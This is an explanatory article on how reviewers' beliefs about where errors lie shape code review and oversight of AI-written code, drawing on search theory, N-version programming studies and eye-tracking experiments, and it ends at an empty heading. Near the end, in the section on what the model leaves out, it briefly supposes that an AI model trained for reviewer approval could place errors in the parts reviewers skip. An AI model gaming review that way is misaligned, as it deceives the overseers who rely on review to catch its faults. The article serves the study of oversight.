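# How oversight of AI work depends on knowing where errors are likely to be

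## Why reviewers look in some places and not in others

A reviewer checks someone else's work before people rely on it. Programmers review each other's code, auditors review company accounts, and AI safety researchers study ways for people to review the work of AI systems more capable than they are. In each case, the reviewer examines only part of the work closely, and chooses that part largely by guessing where errors will be. People learned to make these guesses from human mistakes. AI systems now produce much of the work under review, so it matters whether the guesses are still accurate.

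In code review, developers other than the author read a change to a program before it joins the main code. Davila and Nunes (2021) describe the usual process in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*. The author submits the changed code with a description, and reviewers compare it with the previous version and write comments. They then accept it, reject it or ask for rework. On GitHub, the leading platform for code review, developers call the proposed change a pull request. At Google, another engineer must approve a change by tagging it "looks good to me" before it can go in.

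A financial auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives investors an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for this work in the United States. Its standard *AS 1000* requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of assurance but not certainty, that the statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud.

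Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides. The judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone. Each debater is meant to point out the weak step in the other's argument, so that the judge can check that step instead of the whole argument.

Auditors, code reviewers and debate judges don't check everything. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the auditing standard on sampling, weighs the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion would do, and concludes that full examination is seldom justified. Code reviewers have limited attention. Google's *Small CLs* ("CL" is the company's word for a change) says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that touched more than one file,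 and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Some programmers also doubt that reading everything was ever the right aim; Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI coding tools, said in August that eyeballing every line "has never been the most effective way" to validate a change. A debate judge often could not check the whole argument even with unlimited time, and so depends on the debaters to find the flaw. If the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it is known to contain a flaw but neither debater can feasibly locate it, the judge does not know where to look.

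Reviewers who cannot check everything have to choose where to look, and three terms help describe that choice. A reviewer's **error prior** is their belief, stated or not, about which kinds of errors are likely and where. ("Prior" comes from statistics, where it means what someone believes before seeing the evidence.) An **unexpected error** is one whose location or kind is unlikely under that prior, so the same error can be unexpected to one reviewer and routine to another. The **detection rate** is the share of the errors present that a review finds. It can't be calculated without knowing the total number of errors, which nobody knows in ordinary work.

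### A small change

Suppose a shop wants orders of 50 euros or more to ship free. A developer submits this invented pull request, in which a plus marks a new line and a minus a deleted one:

```
config/settings.yaml
-   payment_timeout_seconds: 30
+   payment_timeout_seconds: 3
+   free_shipping_from: 50

shop/shipping.py
    def shipping_fee(order):
+       if order.total > settings.free_shipping_from:
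+           return 0
        return 5

tests/test_shipping.py
+   def test_large_order_ships_free():
+       assert shipping_fee(Order(total=80)) == 0
```

An experienced reviewer would probably go to the middle file, because it holds the new logic, and check the comparison there. Programmers know from their own work that limits are easy to get wrong. Here, `>` means "more than 50", so a customer whose order is exactly 50 euros wrongly pays for shipping. The test does not expose the error because it covers only an order of 80 euros.

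The other error is in the settings file, where the time allowed for a payment has been cut from 30 seconds to 3. This change has nothing to do with shipping and will make slow payments fail. A reviewer who glances at the file to confirm that the new threshold is there may well overlook it. That review would find one of the two errors and miss the more expensive one.

There is decent evidence that reviewers read in roughly this way. Google's *Navigating a CL in review* advises them to look first at the file with the largest number of logical changes, then take the rest in a suitable sequence. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 30% of the GitHub users said they order files by importance, for instance core logic or security code before auxiliary files. One respondent described filtering out "unimportant parts such as tests, styles, or documentation".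 But the largest group, 42.4% of respondents across all platforms, follow the alphabetical order in which the tools list the files. Uneven attention is therefore partly an accident of file names and fatigue, and not all of it reflects a judgement about where errors are likely. In the shop example, the settings file comes first alphabetically, so a reviewer who skims it does so despite its position.

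For configuration changes, an expectation about where errors are likely to be has been written down. Kansab, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On The Impact of Merge Request Deviations on Code Review Practices*, studied 26,700 proposed changes at a networking software company and worked out, with two of its staff, which kinds fall outside normal review. One kind is changes to build scripts and environment settings. They define these as "requiring little to no review", on the grounds that they do not affect the software's behaviour or introduce logical errors. Most such changes may well be harmless. But the payment timeout would look at first sight like one of them, and the definition assumes that they do not introduce the kind of error it contains.

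Reviewers discuss tests less than the code they test. Sun, Wu and colleagues studied six large open-source projects in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026). In pull requests that changed both kinds of file, reviewers commented on 35.9% of production files and 26.7% of test files. The projects differed widely, with no gap in TensorFlow and only 236 of 24,796 reviewer comments in VSCode concerning tests. A lower defect rate does not seem to justify the neglect, since the 2018 study they replicated, by Spadini and colleagues, found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files. Practice varies, and Google notes that reading the tests first can help because they show what the change is supposed to do.

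### Where error priors come from

Reviewers learn where to look partly from their own mistakes. Anyone who has written `>` for `>=` looks for it afterwards. Experience also teaches people what to skip. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), an eye-tracking study of programmers reading short pieces of code, the more effective readers skipped more, and by the end of a task they had looked at only 69% of the code's elements on average. Skipping made these readers efficient, but it is also how experts come to miss errors. The same paper cites earlier work in which experts missed obvious syntax errors that novices consistently noticed.

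Past bugs are a second source, and easier to write down. Rahman and colleagues recount proposals to rate the risk of changing a file by how often earlier changes had to repair it. Checklists, which early code inspections relied on, let one person use another's error prior. Auditors do something similar when they plan their work around the accounts they know are more likely to contain misstatements. For the remaining accounts, where auditors usually have no special knowledge, the PCAOB recommends sampling and requires that every item in the sampled population have a chance of selection. This gives an auditor some protection against a wrong error prior. Ordinary code review has no equivalent step in which reviewers choose lines at random to examine closely.

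Finally, reviewers use what they know about the author to judge where errors are likely. They read a newcomer's change differently from a veteran's, and a machine's differently from either. Google asks reviewers to look at every line assigned to them, but lets them scan data files and generated code. It warns them not to scan a "human-written class, function, or block of code" and assume that it is fine. "Generated" here presumably means the output of conventional tools, which produce the same text from the same input every time. Code from a language model is also generated, but it can vary for the same input, so that reason for skimming doesn't apply.

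In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on AI-written pull requests, 62.5% of respondents described checking such code more deeply because it can look clean and still be wrong. They listed tests, business logic, edge cases, security and behaviour in production, which together cover most of what a reviewer could check. Reviewers may have learned to distrust AI-written code without learning where its errors are likely to be. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, developers also put more visual effort into evaluating outputs and errors when their help came from Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than when it came from a peer. More effort raises the chance of finding an error anywhere, but it doesn't replace knowing where to look.

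### The claim about AI mistakes

The best-known statement of the problem, Schneier and Sanders's IEEE Spectrum essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), begins from the fact that people can usually guess when and where other people will go wrong. Human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge, and they cluster, so one mistake in calculus suggests more. They increase with fatigue and distraction. They also tend to come with signs of ignorance. Someone who gets some calculus questions wrong will often answer others with "I don't know." Society has built its safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery and count the instruments afterward.

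According to the same argument, large language models do not follow this pattern. Their errors come "at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics", and the models are as confident when wrong as when right. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The conclusion is that people need new safeguards to deal with this kind of mistake, which is itself new.

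This claim needs testing because the essay relies on examples and reports no measurements. The examples describe models that are several generations old. The essay also treats two different ideas as one.

One possibility is that AI errors do not cluster at all but are spread evenly over the work. Finding one error would then not help a reviewer predict where the next might be, and no error prior would be useful. A reviewer who recognised every error he or she read, but had time for only a fifth of the work, would find about a fifth of the errors whichever fifth he or she chose, so old habits about where to look would neither help nor hurt.

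The other idea is that AI errors do cluster, but in places where human errors do not. Habits learned from reviewing human work would then lead a reviewer away from the errors, and picking lines at random would work better. But people can learn a new pattern, and a reviewer who knew where AI errors were likely to be could again find most of them by reading a little of the work.

The full text, also on the blog Schneier on Security, supports the second idea more than its main statement suggests. Schneier and Sanders note that models tend to use words that were common in their training data, such as familiar place names, and that some retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. A reviewer could use these regularities. Mistakes described as "seemingly random" may be random only with respect to the categories people use to sort them, such as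 topic or difficulty. Collections of defects in AI-written code offer a way to test this for software.

Ray Dillinger, a reader of the blog, raised a problem for the second idea in particular. He wrote that models trained two years apart make different mistakes in different proportions, so anyone who adapts to one generation's errors will face different ones in the next. Knowledge of where errors are likely in human work stays useful for a whole career, but the same knowledge about AI work might need replacing with every release. How quickly it goes out of date is also an empirical question.

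A hesitant comment or a clumsy function shows a reviewer where the author was unsure. If AI-written code is equally smooth throughout, reviewers lose that cue, even when the errors are clustered.

### Three ways to miss an error

Reviewers can miss the problem with the payment timeout in different ways. One might never read the line. Another might read it without noticing anything odd about the 3. A third might notice the 3 but assume the author had a reason for it. All three would approve the work, but each failure needs a different remedy.

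The distinction comes from radiology, where Kundel and Nodine recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* sets out their scheme:

- In a *search error* the eyes never settle on the nodule.
- In a *recognition error* they settle on or near it (within 2.8 degrees of visual angle) for less than 600 milliseconds, and the radiologist does not pick it out from the background.
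- In a *decision error* they stay longer than that, and the radiologist still does not report it.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Even if someone had pointed these radiologists to every spot they didn't look at, most of the misses would have remained.

The exact shares deserve little weight outside that task. A single time limit separates recognition errors from decision errors, but *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cautions that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so the limit may put some misses in the wrong class. The shares also change with the material. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a relatively small proportion of misses in chest CT scans, and that readers made almost no search errors when they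 moved through a three-dimensional reconstruction of the colon.

The scheme also applies to other kinds of review because a reviewer's expectations about where errors are likely can affect each stage. They influence where the reviewer looks, what stands out there, and how much evidence the reviewer wants before treating an oddity as a fault. Auditors recognise failure at the later stages as a separate risk. The PCAOB warns in AS 2315, in the wording that applies until December 15, 2026, that auditors may fail to recognise misstatements in documents they have examined, and that examining every item would not prevent this.

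Omissions fit the scheme less well because there is no location to inspect. An auditor who samples recorded debts will never find an unrecorded one, so the remedy is to sample from another source, such as later payments. Code reviewers have the same problem when a file should have changed but did not. Of the reviewers who described their difficulties to Rahman and colleagues, 21.8% mentioned checking that a change was complete.

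In software, the three kinds of miss are also hard to tell apart afterwards. Most large studies of code review count comments. If a file has none, the code may be correct, a reviewer may have read it without commenting, or nobody may have opened it.

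## Theory: what a wrong expectation costs

Search theory is the mathematics of looking for something with limited effort, and it can be used to calculate how much a wrong error prior hurts a search. It began in the US Navy during the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and others worked out how ships and aircraft should look for submarines. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) covers how best to divide a fixed amount of effort among the places where a target might be. Stone's textbook *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) developed the mathematics rigorously. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) lists among the theory's successes the searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the nuclear submarine Scorpion in 1968.

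### Dividing thirty minutes

Suppose a change has four parts and contains one error. The reviewer thinks the error is in part i with probability pᵢ. If the error is in part i, a reviewer who reads that part for tᵢ minutes will find it with probability 1 − exp(−tᵢ/10), which is 63% for ten minutes and 86% for twenty.

Morse (1974) derives the exponential in *Search Theory* by treating a search as a series of random glances. If each glance has a small chance g of picking out the target, then n glances all miss it with probability (1 − g)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−gn). Morse reports that the formula roughly fits people scanning unsorted shelves for a book at 100 to 200 books a minute. A perfectly orderly search would cover everything in the time random glances take to reach a 63% chance of success. Code reviewers probably fall in between, because they read partly in order but also jump about,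 reread, and look straight at errors without recognising them. The ten-minute constant is invented for this example.

The reviewer's chance of finding the error is the sum of pᵢ(1 − exp(−tᵢ/10)) over the four parts. One more minute on part i adds about (pᵢ/10) exp(−tᵢ/10) to that sum. If a minute is worth more in one part than in another, the reviewer gains by moving time to the part where it is worth more. In the best plan no such move is left, which means that for some threshold c:

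```
pᵢ exp(−tᵢ/10) = c     in every part that gets time
pᵢ ≤ c                 in every part that gets none
```

The time for a part is then 10 ln(pᵢ/c), and a part whose prior is below c gets no time. The threshold c falls as the total time grows. Richardson proves, with Lagrange multipliers, that no other plan using the same effort or less can do better. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extends Koopman's result to a wider class of detection functions, so the exponential isn't essential.

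Suppose the priors are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the reviewer has 30 minutes. The first part is twice as likely as the second to hold the error, so it gets 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, more minutes. The first part therefore gets 18.5 minutes and the second gets 11.5. The threshold is then 0.095, which is above the third part's prior of 0.08, so the reviewer spends no time on the other two parts. The third part would get time only if the review were longer than 33 minutes, and the fourth only if it were longer than 75. The reviewer expects this plan to find the error 71% of the time.

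Skipping half of the change follows from the reviewer's beliefs, though it may look careless. After 30 minutes without finding anything, the reviewer should think that an error, if there is one, has a 33% chance of being in the first part, 33% in the second, 28% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The parts they have read closely are therefore still the most likely to contain an error.

### When the prior is wrong

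Now suppose that errors in such changes are equally likely to be in any of the four parts. A reviewer following the plan still has an 84% chance of finding an error in the first part and a 68% chance in the second, but finds nothing in the other two, so the overall detection rate is 38%. A reviewer who spent 7.5 minutes on each part would find 53% of errors, wherever they were.

The loss comes from diminishing returns. A reviewer who recognised every error on sight would not face them, but here the reviewer achieves far less in the eighteenth minute on the first part than they would have in the first minute on the third part.

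*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) draws a general distinction between the chance of success a searcher believes in and the true chance. The theory's best plan maximises only the believed chance. In one example, the searcher gives one place a two-thirds chance of holding the target and another place one third, and the target is in the likelier place. With 20 minutes of search, in the units used here, the best plan finds the target 74% of the time. A plan that spends more of those minutes on the likelier place finds it 82% of the time, although the searcher would have rated that plan slightly worse.

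That comparison relies on hindsight. Hong points out that the plan with the highest true chance of success would put all its effort where the target is, which nobody knows in advance. An objective distribution of locations would help, but it would require the same loss to happen many times, and submarine losses don't repeat that way. Reviewers are better placed because they see similar changes every day. A team could learn where the errors in those changes really are if it had some way to find the ones its reviews missed.

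Hong also proves that the true chance of success approaches 100% as the search gets longer, if the prior gives the target's real location some weight. In the four-part example, a two-hour review, which is longer than most, would find 89% of evenly spread errors with the same wrong prior, compared with 95% if the reviewer split the time equally among the parts.

A wrong prior also makes a clean review look more reassuring than it is. Suppose that before the review there was an even chance that the change contained one error, and that the review misses a share m of errors. If the review finds nothing, the chance that an error remains is m/(1 + m). The reviewer believes m is 0.29 and concludes that this chance is 22%, but m is actually 0.62 and the chance is 38%. The reviewer can't tell from the review that the estimate is too low. If an error remains, the odds are about four to one that it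 is in a part the reviewer never opened.

### A second reviewer with the same habits

Teams that want more assurance often add a second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer works separately but has the same prior, and therefore follows the same plan. Each reviewer misses 62% of the evenly spread errors. If they missed errors independently, 38% of these errors (0.62 × 0.62) would get past both. But 53% get past both, because half of the errors are in parts that neither reviewer reads.

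An error that both reviewers overlook, more often than chance would predict if they were independent, is a shared miss. The excess has a simple formula. Write mᵢ for the probability that a reviewer misses an error in part i, which here is 0.16, 0.32, 1 and 1. The two reviewers never confer, so for an error in a known part the chance that both miss it is mᵢ². Averaged over errors, that gives:

```
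share both miss = average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m
                  0.53          = 0.38            + 0.15
```

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much easier some errors are to find than others. It is never negative, so two reviewers of the same kind can't do better than independence predicts. The second review helps the team very little. Two clean reviews lower the true chance of a remaining error from 38% to 35%, while the reviewers, trusting their shared prior, would estimate it at 13%.

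If the second reviewer instead spent the 18.5 and 11.5 minutes on the third and fourth parts, the share of errors that both miss would fall to 24%, lower than if their misses were independent. The team would probably never choose this arrangement, because under its prior it would expect the mixed pair to find 79% of errors and the matching pair 86%. The true figures are 76% and 47%. Two reviewers who each divided their time equally among the parts would together miss 22% of errors, and their misses would be exactly independent because every part is equally hard.

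### Programs that fail together

The formula comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, as worn-out hardware components roughly do. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this was unlikely even if the teams never spoke to each other.

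Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers and ask, for each input, what share of them would write a program that fails on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of the square of that share, so it exceeds the independent prediction by the variance of the share, as it does for reviewers. They prove that failures are independent only if the share is the same for practically every input. Their example is two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

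The difference looks trivial with coins but can be large with reliable programs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. Even rare failures can therefore be strongly correlated. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding versions makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. In review, by contrast, one reviewer who finds and explains an error can be enough, so an extra reviewer at worst adds nothing.

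Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

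Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, while the number expected from their individual failure rates was about 127 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities shared errors, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several errors that others also made. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

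About half of the errors found occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations. One is that parts of the problem are harder for everyone. Another is that testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one person and leaves the common misconceptions. In that case, the errors that reach a late reviewer would disproportionately be ones that many people make.

The evidence is very strong for this one problem, but the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other problems. They conclude that using multiple versions may help less than it would if their errors were independent, not that it is useless. The method was long rare because it was expensive. Language models have made it cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting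 with many versions again. Finding out how far the errors of different AI models coincide requires measurement.

### Different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A problem that is hard for one team may then be easy for the other. The variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is, the two teams fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The reviewer who read the third and fourth parts is an example.

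Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended these results from making errors to finding them. Their data came from an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight seeded errors, which are planted on purpose to count how many people find them. They used results from 27 computer science students who read the code and 36 who ran tests. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one error that only 15% of the code readers missed, and 81% of the readers missed another that 28% of the testers missed.

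From such rates they calculated how many errors in each program two people would both miss:

| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best in both programs, although it did better than independence would predict only in the second. These figures were calculated from individual results, not observed in actual pairs, and sixteen errors is a small sample. The general argument for mixing methods is firmer. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two rounds of either method would leave the program equally unreliable, one round of each leaves it more reliable, unless exactly the same errors are hard to find with both methods. In practice, it is difficult to know how different two methods are, since two reviewers with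 different job titles may still skip the same settings file.

### When to rely on a prior

Even a partly wrong prior can be better than none. The table gives the detection rates of three 30-minute plans for the original four-part change. In the last column, the errors are distributed in the reverse order of the prior, with 60% in the fourth part and 2% in the first.

| Minutes on each part | Errors follow the prior | Errors spread evenly | Errors in reverse order |
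|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5, 11.5, 0, 0 | 71% | 38% | 7% |
| 7.5 each | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 13.8, 9.5, 4.4, 2.4 | 67% | 48% | 30% |

The plan in the bottom row is best for a reviewer who thinks it equally likely that the prior is right and that errors are spread evenly. It loses less than five percentage points if the prior is right and gains ten if errors are spread evenly.

Schneier and Sanders's claim about AI mistakes could mean that the errors do not cluster or that they cluster in unfamiliar places. The second possibility is more dangerous for a reviewer who keeps old habits. Suppose some share of errors still follows the old pattern and the rest are spread evenly. A reviewer who relies fully on the old pattern then does better than one who spends equal time everywhere, as long as that share is above 44%. If the rest instead follow the reverse of the old pattern, the share has to be above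 71%.

The case for relying on the prior is stronger when a reviewer has less time. In a five-minute review, spending all the time on the first part, where errors are most likely under the prior, finds 24% of errors if the prior is right, while dividing the time equally finds 12%. If errors are spread evenly, the figures are 10% and 12%, so the reviewer loses little by relying on the prior even when it is wrong. Relying on the prior is harder to defend in a long review meant to find every error.

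The analysis so far treats all errors as equally important. Iida (1984) studied a searcher whose reward depends on which box the target is in. A reviewer can apply the simplest version of this idea by multiplying each part's prior probability of holding the error by the harm an error there would do. A part with a 2% chance of holding the error deserves as much time as one with a 60% chance if the error would do thirty times the damage. This is a reason to read the payment settings even if an error there is unlikely.

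### What the model leaves out

In the model, the reviewer learns only that time spent in a place has not turned up an error. A real reviewer who notices a strange timeout setting will look harder at the other settings, and may revise the whole prior. Reading also improves understanding, so the second ten minutes on a difficult part can be more useful than the first. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) addresses a similar problem, in which a searcher divides effort between looking for the object and getting better at detecting it. If returns increase at first, dividing time among many parts can be a mistake, because the reviewer understands no part well enough to see what is wrong.

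Reviewers who learn from past reviews can stay wrong about the parts they skip. The reviewer in the example finds errors only in the first two parts because they read only those. If errors are spread evenly, 55% of the errors they find will come from the first part and 45% from the second. Careful records might show that the second part yields more errors than its prior implies, but not that the third and fourth parts hold half of the errors. A reviewer who relied on experience would therefore feel justified in skipping those two parts.

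In the model, each error is also in a single place. Many software errors are mismatches between two places, such as a function that now returns euros and a caller that still expects cents. Knight and Leveson left such errors out of their conclusions because their programs were small, and many faults in large systems arise where components connect. Suppose that a reviewer must notice the relevant detail in both parts to see the error, and that each of the six possible pairs of parts is equally likely to contain it. The concentrated plan then finds 10% of the errors and equal time finds only 28%, because two separate searches have to succeed.

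Finally, the theory assumes that the target does not respond to the search. Dambreville and Le Cadre (2001), in *Distribution of continuous search effort for the detection of a target*, note that a fixed prior rules out any reaction, and turn to a game in which the searcher prepares for the worst the target can do. A fraudster who knows which accounts the auditor examines is such a target. An AI model trained to win reviewers' approval might become one too, if errors in the parts they skip go unpunished. If the author knows the plan, a reviewer who concentrates on the first two parts finds nothing, because the error will be in the third or fourth. When the four parts are equally difficult, spending equal time on each gives the best guarantee, since it finds 53% of errors whatever the author does.

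## Eye-tracking and controlled experiments in code review

Someone building a search model can assume how long a reviewer spends on each part of a change. To measure it, researchers record reviewers' eye movements. An eye-tracker is a camera, often fixed to the edge of the screen, that detects dozens of times a second where a person is looking. Software then matches those points to lines of code.

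*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms these studies share. A *fixation* is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one point, during which the reader takes in what is there. A *saccade* is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. An *area of interest* is a region, such as one function, that researchers mark out so they can add up the time a reader spends in it.

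A fixation on a faulty line rules out a search error, but the reviewer may still have made a recognition error or a decision error. It also doesn't show whether the reviewer lingered because they suspected the line, found it hard to read, or let their mind wander. An eye-tracker can't record an error prior directly. To show that a prior affects what reviewers find, an experiment has to change what they expect without changing the code or its position on the screen, then check whether they find different errors, and few experiments do all of this.

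### The first scan

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006), Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues recorded code reviewers' eye movements to learn what the better reviewers were doing. Trials of review methods such as checklists had given contradictory results, and performance varied more between people using the same method than between methods. Uwano and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used eye movements to compare individual reviewers.

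Five graduate students reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one seeded error, such as a loop that ran while `i < n` when it should have run while `i <= n`. The students knew there was exactly one error and had five minutes to find it. They usually read the whole program briefly and then went back to particular parts. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Students who hurried this first scan took up to 2.5 times as long as average to find the error. Those who spent at least 80% of the average time on the scan found it faster than average.

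Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful scan gives the reviewer more suspicious lines to return to, while a hasty one leaves them stuck on irrelevant lines. Reviewers may use the scan to adapt a general prior to the program in front of them. But the result is based on 27 usable recordings of five people, and a long scan may just be a sign of a careful student. Reading everything first is also much easier with 20 lines than with 1,000.

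In interviews afterwards, the students described only their general strategy when shown the code again, but when they saw a replay of their eye movements, they could say why they had passed over particular lines. One had assumed that an input routine was correct because it was "written in a typical way". That is a prior belief about how likely a specific piece of code is to contain errors, and a reviewer who judges code this way will spend little time on any code that looks conventional.

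Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) studied the question again in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, with experts as well as novices. The experts performed better and had shorter scans, so a long scan is not good in itself. An expert may need less time to get the same overview.

After the scan, readers seem to focus on certain kinds of code. *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* compared showing the old and new versions side by side with merging them into a single column. Participants looked mainly at conditions, variables and changed lines, and the choice of display made no statistically significant difference. Programmers would read this way if they had learned that conditions often go wrong, but also if they merely found conditions harder to follow.

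### What reviewers believe about the author

Several experiments changed only what reviewers believed about the code's origin. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave ten students six bug fixes for a large open-source charting program. Each student saw three fixes labeled with the name of an automatic repair tool and three with a human name, regardless of their real source. The students looked more at the code itself when the fix was labeled as human and more at the tests when it was labeled as machine-written. Their accuracy and total time did not differ between the two labels.

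Looking at the tests would have been sensible, because repair tools often produced fixes that passed the available tests without dealing with the cause of the bug, but we don't know whether the students had this in mind. The statistics are also doubtful. For the shift in attention, Bertram and colleagues report an F statistic of 2.149 with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom and call it significant at the 5% level, but those numbers correspond to a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. One of the figures may be a misprint, but the finding would be tentative anyway with only ten participants.

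*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) found that participants were less likely to accept pull requests that appeared to come from machines and more likely to accept those that appeared to come from women.

Labels can also change how reviewers look at code even when they carry no information about where the errors are. *An Eye for Trust* had 37 students review fixes to the same charting program, each marked as high or low priority. The students put more visual effort into the high-priority fixes, distributed their attention differently and rated the quality higher, although the study controlled for quality. They were no more or less willing to accept the fixes, and did not think that the priority had influenced them. Presenting the code's author as a senior developer at $100 an hour or a junior one at $40 also changed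 where the students looked, but made no significant difference to their performance. A change in gaze after a label is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has any particular belief about where the errors are.

### Human code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues ran a more careful experiment of this kind with working programmers and told them that some of the code came from a language model. The 32 participants worked at 20 organisations in two European countries and had seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file.

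People had written all of the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and Copilot. But in two of each participant's four files, a comment attributed one or two passages to "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in how they read it therefore came from the label, not the quality of the code.

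Participants fixated on labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages and grew with complexity. On six lines with nested conditions, reviewers spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15, an increase of a third. On a 25-line passage they spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60%, which was the largest effect on any single passage.

Saccade length did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. They conclude that reviewers gave labelled code more time but the same scrutiny, even though many said they had been more thorough. The measure may not support that conclusion. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace spends twice as long on it with saccades of the same length, and most people would call that more thorough. Bertram and colleagues interpreted short saccades in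 nearly the opposite way, as a sign of random and inefficient search.

The extra time may also have causes other than suspicion of AI. The label was a highlighted block that stood out on the screen and contained the prompt. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Checking code against a specification takes time even when a person wrote the code.

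The experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues chose not to score detection. They planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but told participants that their performance would not be assessed. In the search model, spending sixteen minutes on a part instead of ten raises the chance of finding an error there from 63% to 80%, but only if the reviewer uses the extra time to search. A reviewer who has already seen the fault and judged it harmless may gain nothing from looking at it for longer.

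The interviews are more informative than the gaze data about where participants expected errors. Twenty participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other twelve had changed their criteria depending on whether they trusted AI. Those who trusted it expected sound logic and poor style, so they checked readability and consistency. Those who distrusted it expected logical errors that would get past the tests, so they concentrated on what the code did. The same label had therefore prompted contradictory expectations, at least one of which must have been a poor guide to any given model's code.

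One game developer reported judging strange code differently depending on whether a person or an AI had written it. The developer assumed that a person probably had a reason for writing something oddly complex, but thought the same oddity looked wrong in an AI-written function. A reviewer who sees a problem and finds an excuse for it makes a decision error. An AI label could reduce such errors without changing where reviewers look. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished participants who had changed their criteria from those who had not.

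### AI code with and without a label

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair code that the AI assistant Copilot had written in three small Java projects, and looked at how well they did. The researchers worded the prompts so that Copilot would make representative mistakes. In a zoo program, for instance, the code that created a lion set the colour of its feathers.

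Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code, while the others often did not realise it. The informed group searched more, did better at finding and repairing the errors, and reported a higher mental workload. This suggests that labelling code as AI-written can improve results as well as change how people read it.

The reason the informed group did better is hard to establish. Participants could use Copilot during the task, and the informed group used it more. That group may have expected different errors, tried harder or had more help. Many participants were also beginners in Java, and 12 of the 28 had only just finished an introductory course. An experienced reviewer might gain less from the warning, or might make better use of it.

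### File order

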